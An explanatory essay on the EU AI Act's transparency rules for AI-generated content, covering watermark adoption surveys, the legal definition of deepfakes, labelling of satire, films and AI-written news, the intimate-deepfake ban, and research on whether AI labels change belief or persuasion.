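*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested 50 widely used image generators before Article 50 applied. It prompted each one for a picture of a PhD student and for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump at McDonald's, then examined the images, the documentation and any available code. Only 19 systems (38%) used machine-readable marks. Twelve used metadata and eight used invisible watermarks (Gemini used both).

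Eight of the ten systems from companies that ran their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40. Some apps used models whose developers marked images in their own products, but the apps' images lacked those marks. Recitals 133 and 135 are meant to prevent this failure of cooperation. The overall figure of 38% may be slightly too low, because the researchers could not find a watermark if its provider neither disclosed it nor published a detector.

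In June 2026, *AI Watermarking* (2026) still described marking as "limited but growing" and most common for images. In September, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of labelling on four social media platforms, recorded the marks on its test files before uploading them. The test images from Meta, CapCut, Grok, Gemini, Adobe, Kling, OpenAI and Runway all carried an AI signal in their metadata, and those from Gemini, OpenAI and Runway also carried Google's SynthID watermark.

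This is better than 38%, but the comparison overstates the industry's progress, because five of the eight companies or products had already marked their images in the 2025 survey. The clearest progress is at OpenAI and Runway. Rijsbosch and colleagues had found only C2PA marks there, and both now have a watermark as well. Neither audit covers the period after 2 December 2026, when the extra time for older generators ended. The 29 smaller systems that left their images unmarked in 2025 should be tested next.

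## A deepfake, a satire and an AI-written news article

Someone watching a video cannot see a watermark or read the file's metadata. Under recital 134 and Article 50(4), deployers must therefore also label deepfakes and some AI-written text. Article 50(5) requires the label to be present when a person first sees or hears the content.

### What counts as a deepfake

Article 3(60) defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, sound recording or video that resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event and falsely appears to a person to be authentic or truthful. The definition therefore excludes text.

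Most disputes will probably concern false appearance. The European Commission considers content authentic if it is what it purports to be, such as a recording of a real performance, and truthful if what it shows is correct. Content has a false appearance if it fails either test. One of the Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on the year's results. The results may be accurate and the executive may have approved every word, but she never gave the speech. The company need not have intended to deceive anyone.

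For the Commission, content can count as a deepfake if it would deceive children or people with little experience of AI who are foreseeably in the audience. The words "to a person" in the definition support this reading, which departs from the average-viewer standard used for Article 50(1). A deployer only has to consider the audience it can foresee, so a clip made for a staff newsletter does not become a deepfake just because someone might leak it.

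Colour correction, noise reduction and the removal of a passer-by are usually too minor to create a deepfake. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) gives a harder example, Google's Best Take feature, which swaps faces in group photos so that everyone is smiling with their eyes open. Under the Commission's approach, whether the result is a deepfake depends on how the change affects viewers' understanding. Making a sales team smile in a photo on a company website is a cosmetic adjustment. If a press office used the feature to make a minister smile at a memorial service, the photo would mislead people about how she behaved and would need a label.

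### Whether the subject must exist

If a clinic advertises with a video of an AI-generated doctor who has never existed, the Commission would still count the video as a deepfake. Article 3(60) and recital 134 both refer to "existing" persons, but the Commission considers it enough that a subject "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". It excludes only unrealistic subjects, such as dragons or elephants driving cars.

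The argument for this reading is that patients who trust the doctor are misled whether or not the face belongs to a real person. The word "existing" is also hard to take literally for events, since an explosion that never happened is among the most dangerous things to fake.

The wording of the definition counts against the Commission's reading. An invented doctor resembles doctors in general, but no existing person. The Commission's reading also makes the word "existing" almost redundant, because the false-appearance test already excludes things like dragons, which nobody would take for authentic. Lawmakers who wanted to cover everything plausible could have written "realistic". The recital doesn't support the Commission on this point, since it also uses the word "existing".

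The objection based on the wording is stronger, and a court could well accept it. The dispute matters only for wholly invented scenes, such as a testimonial from a non-existent patient in front of a blank wall. Most deceptive content includes something real, such as a recognisable street or a product on sale. A cautious clinic would label an invented scene anyway, because adding a label takes little effort.

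### A politician's speech

Suppose a lobby group uses AI to make a video in which a real energy minister appears to announce petrol rationing, and posts it online. The likeness is close and viewers could believe the announcement. The group is acting professionally, so it must label the video in full.

Groups that signed the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* must use the EU icon or an equivalent label. The main element is the capital letters "AI", in English unless national language law prevents it. The AI Office designed three free versions, which read "AI generated", "AI modified" and "AI". In user tests in several member states, people noticed all the designs, but those with an explanatory word were clearer. The icon's position depends on the content.

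| Content | Where the Code puts the label |
|---|---|
| Video | In the picture, for example top right, from the start; again at intervals where possible, and after breaks |
| Image | On the image, clear of other overlays |
| Audio | A spoken disclaimer at the start, with reminders in long or live recordings; also an icon if there is a screen |
| Text | At the top or near the headline |
| Evident art or satire online | May be beside the frame, if people can see it without clicking |
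| Evident art in a cinema or gallery | May be on the ticket, at the entrance or in a leaflet |

The repetition in videos is for people who join late or see only a clip. The lobby group may also rely on a platform's own labelling tool if the result is clear enough.

A private individual who made the same video as a hobby would have no duty to label it. The European Commission lists deepfakes that people spread on social media "in their personal capacity" among the uses outside the Act. The exclusion does not apply if the person regularly earns money from the activity or acts for an organisation, so it would not cover an influencer's paid posts or a video made for a political party. The law firm Gleiss Lutz expects a narrow interpretation of the exclusion.

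Article 2(10) leaves some room to argue otherwise, because it requires a "purely personal" activity, and a fake ministerial announcement aimed at thousands of strangers is hardly that. But the Commission's example doesn't distinguish between a joke for friends and a political fake. If the Commission's reading is right, a video can deceive viewers in the way recital 134 describes without anyone breaking the labelling rule. The provider of the generator must still mark the video, which gives platforms a chance to detect it.

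### A satirical image and a film with a dead actor

Recital 134 eases the duty to disclose deepfakes in evidently creative, satirical, artistic or fictional works, to protect freedom of expression and freedom of the arts and sciences under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Deployers must still disclose the deepfake, but in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". A prominent label can spoil a joke or break the illusion of a film. But removing the duty altogether would have let deployers avoid disclosure by claiming their deepfakes were art, and even willing audiences can be wrong about what they are seeing.

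A satirical magazine might publish a photorealistic image of a finance minister begging outside a metro station after she has cut pensions. The satire can be evident even to readers who believe that she posed for the photograph. The lighter regime is for works like this, whose satirical nature is evident although the image looks real. A picture of the minister riding a dragon would need no label, because everybody would see that it was fabricated and it would therefore not be a deepfake.

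To decide whether satire is evident, the Commission considers where it is published, what the audience expects and its style, such as irony or exaggeration. The magazine's own page makes the joke clear. If the magazine posted the picture on a general news feed under a neutral headline, the picture would probably need the full label, because the Commission excludes anything ambiguous from the lighter regime.

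The Commission adds that when a deepfake is both informative and creative, the informative character "should always prevail" and the full label applies. This goes too far, because Article 50(4) contains no such rule and much political satire tells people about a real decision while mocking it. There is good reason to require a full label when it is unclear whether a programme is satire, but a programme can be informative and still be unmistakably satirical.

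The Commission treats a digital replica of a dead actor in a film as a deepfake within an evidently artistic work, because viewers know that the story is fiction but may believe they are watching an old performance. It does not treat real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie as a deepfake. The studio can disclose the replica on the cinema ticket or beside the video on a streaming service. The Code also mentions end credits, but these are hard to reconcile with the requirement, in both the Code and Article 50(5), to inform people no later than their first exposure, so opening credits are safer.

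Wiggin, a law firm that works for the media industry, compares the rules to "fitting a square peg in a round hole", since simulated reality is the essence of film-making. This objection is much weaker against a line of text on a ticket than it would be against a permanent icon on the screen, where it would be serious.

Recital 134 makes the treatment of artistic deepfakes "subject to appropriate safeguards for the rights and freedoms of third parties". Article 50(4) has no such condition, so a studio that infringed someone's rights would not lose the lighter regime for that reason alone, but it would still be liable for the infringement. Data protection law covers only living people, so the dead actor's family would have to rely mainly on intellectual property and any protection national law gives to a dead person's image and voice.

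### An AI-written news summary

A newspaper's website uses AI to summarise a reporter's article about a town council decision. Under Article 50(4), the newspaper must label the summary if it publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, unless the editorial exemption applies.

The European Commission considers text published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. A summary that a chatbot writes for one reader needs no label because only that reader sees it. Public interest is broad and includes politics, health, consumer safety and cultural developments that people may debate. Fantasy novels fall outside it, as do product descriptions that make no claims about matters such as health or safety.

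The exemption has two conditions. First, a human must have reviewed the text, or an editor must have exercised control over it. Second, a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject, examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spelling check, a review by another AI system or a quick approval is not enough. If the newspaper has AI rewrite the summary after the editor approves it, the exemption no longer applies. The newspaper should also make it easy to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

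Article 50(4) requires only "a process of human review or editorial control" and does not mention fact-checking. The Commission's stricter reading is still persuasive, because otherwise an employee could remove the disclosure duty by clicking "approve" on a hundred articles an hour. The requirements for proof are weaker, since the Code lets news media rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must name the responsible person and describe their review arrangements, but need not record individual reviews. An inspector could therefore confirm that a publisher has a procedure without learning whether anyone had read a particular summary.

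Publishers have a reason to want the exemption. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a set of 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. If avoiding the label leads a newspaper to check its AI summaries properly, readers benefit. Recital 134 does not explain the exemption, but the most plausible reason is accountability, because readers can hold the publisher responsible for a wrong summary just as they could for a reporter's mistake.

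Deepfakes have no equivalent exemption. If the newspaper illustrated the summary with a realistic AI picture of the council meeting, it would have to label the picture even if an editor had checked both.

### A label does not make content lawful

If the energy minister reports the rationing video to a platform as illegal, the platform must decide without regard to the label. This follows from the end of recital 136, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The platform cannot clear the video because the lobby group labelled it, or remove it merely because the label shows that it is AI-generated. The think tank interface supports keeping labelling and legality separate in its *Position Statement*, arguing that the AI Act regulates AI systems and their use, while the Digital Services Act and national laws deal with content.

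The European Commission's *Recital 137* page gives the corresponding rule for deployers and adds that other transparency duties still apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows why this matters, because it bans intimate deepfakes made without the person's explicit consent. The ban covers images, video and audio, and it extends to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

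Providers break the ban if they supply a system intended to generate the banned material. They also break it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A general image generator therefore remains lawful if its filters and other safeguards are adequate. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make such material. For child sexual abuse material, consent is irrelevant, but national law may provide a "without right" defence. This defence can cover medical or scientific purposes (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*).

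The ban applies even if the image is labelled or satirical. It covers a photorealistic nude of the finance minister that the magazine marks "AI generated" and sets on the moon, because only the depiction of the person has to be realistic. For the same reason, it does not cover a cartoon. In the law's recitals, the European Parliament and Council accept that the ban interferes with freedom of expression but defend it as limited to realistic depictions of identifiable people without consent. The ban on use applies to deployers, so it apparently does not cover a private individual who makes such an image at home, though criminal law may. The provider of the generator is still bound by the law in that case.

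### What labels change

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people disregard a deepfake after being told it is one. In one experiment, 275 Americans watched a video of a fictional local official who appeared to admit taking a bribe. Some saw an actor's real performance, some a face-swapped deepfake, and some a version with noise covering the confession. Before watching, they received no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video had been flagged as one. The table gives the share who judged the official guilty because of the video.

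| Video | No warning | General reminder | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real performance | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Confession covered by noise | 10.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

The specific warning greatly reduced the deepfake's influence but did not eliminate it. Disbelief in the warning does not fully explain the remaining influence, because in an earlier experiment with 175 participants, 53.8% of the warned viewers who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to find the official guilty. A third experiment, with 223 British participants and a vegan influencer who appeared to confess to eating meat, produced a similar fall, from 87.5% to 56.0%. The groups were small, and because the characters were fictional, some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story. The percentages may not apply to a real minister.

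In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested labels on misleading AI images from social media with 7,579 American participants. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect, and did not detectably change people's willingness to share the post. A "manipulated" label reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations. In the second experiment, a label that combined AI origin with a warning that the image could mislead reduced belief by 0.34. The EU icon resembles the weakest of these labels because it discloses AI origin without a warning.

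For text, the effect may be smaller still. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of those who saw an AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the label did not significantly change how far they were persuaded. It attributed the messages to an "expert AI model", which may have sounded reassuring.

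The Code's drafters write that the label is meant to inform people of the content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. For text, this is a good answer to such findings, because Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in their messages, and an accurate argument is no worse because AI wrote it. The answer is less satisfactory for deepfakes, because a faked confession proves nothing precisely because it is artificial. Warnings also do not always convince people that content is artificial. In Clark and Lewandowsky's third experiment, only 60% of those warned about the deepfake judged it to be one afterwards. These results do not refute recital 134, which asks only for disclosure, but they give little reason to hope that labels alone will prevent the manipulation and electoral harm described in recitals 133 and 136.

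Labels could also affect trust in unlabelled content. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment with a representative British sample, raises the possibility that readers will assume unlabelled text is human-written and trust it more, even when it is false. Evidence from Gallegos and colleagues is mildly reassuring. Among participants who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. That may change as people get used to the icon.

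General warnings can lead people to mistake genuine videos for fakes. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers told participants that at least one of the videos was a deepfake. Nearly half flagged more than one, although only one was fake. Article 50(4) avoids this problem by attaching the label to specific content, but that makes wrong labels more damaging. In Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment, falsely flagging the real performance as a deepfake cut the share of participants who relied on it from 89.7% to 65.8%. Article 50(4) penalises missing labels but does not mention false ones, so a politician caught on a genuine recording could benefit if someone added an "AI" icon to a copy.
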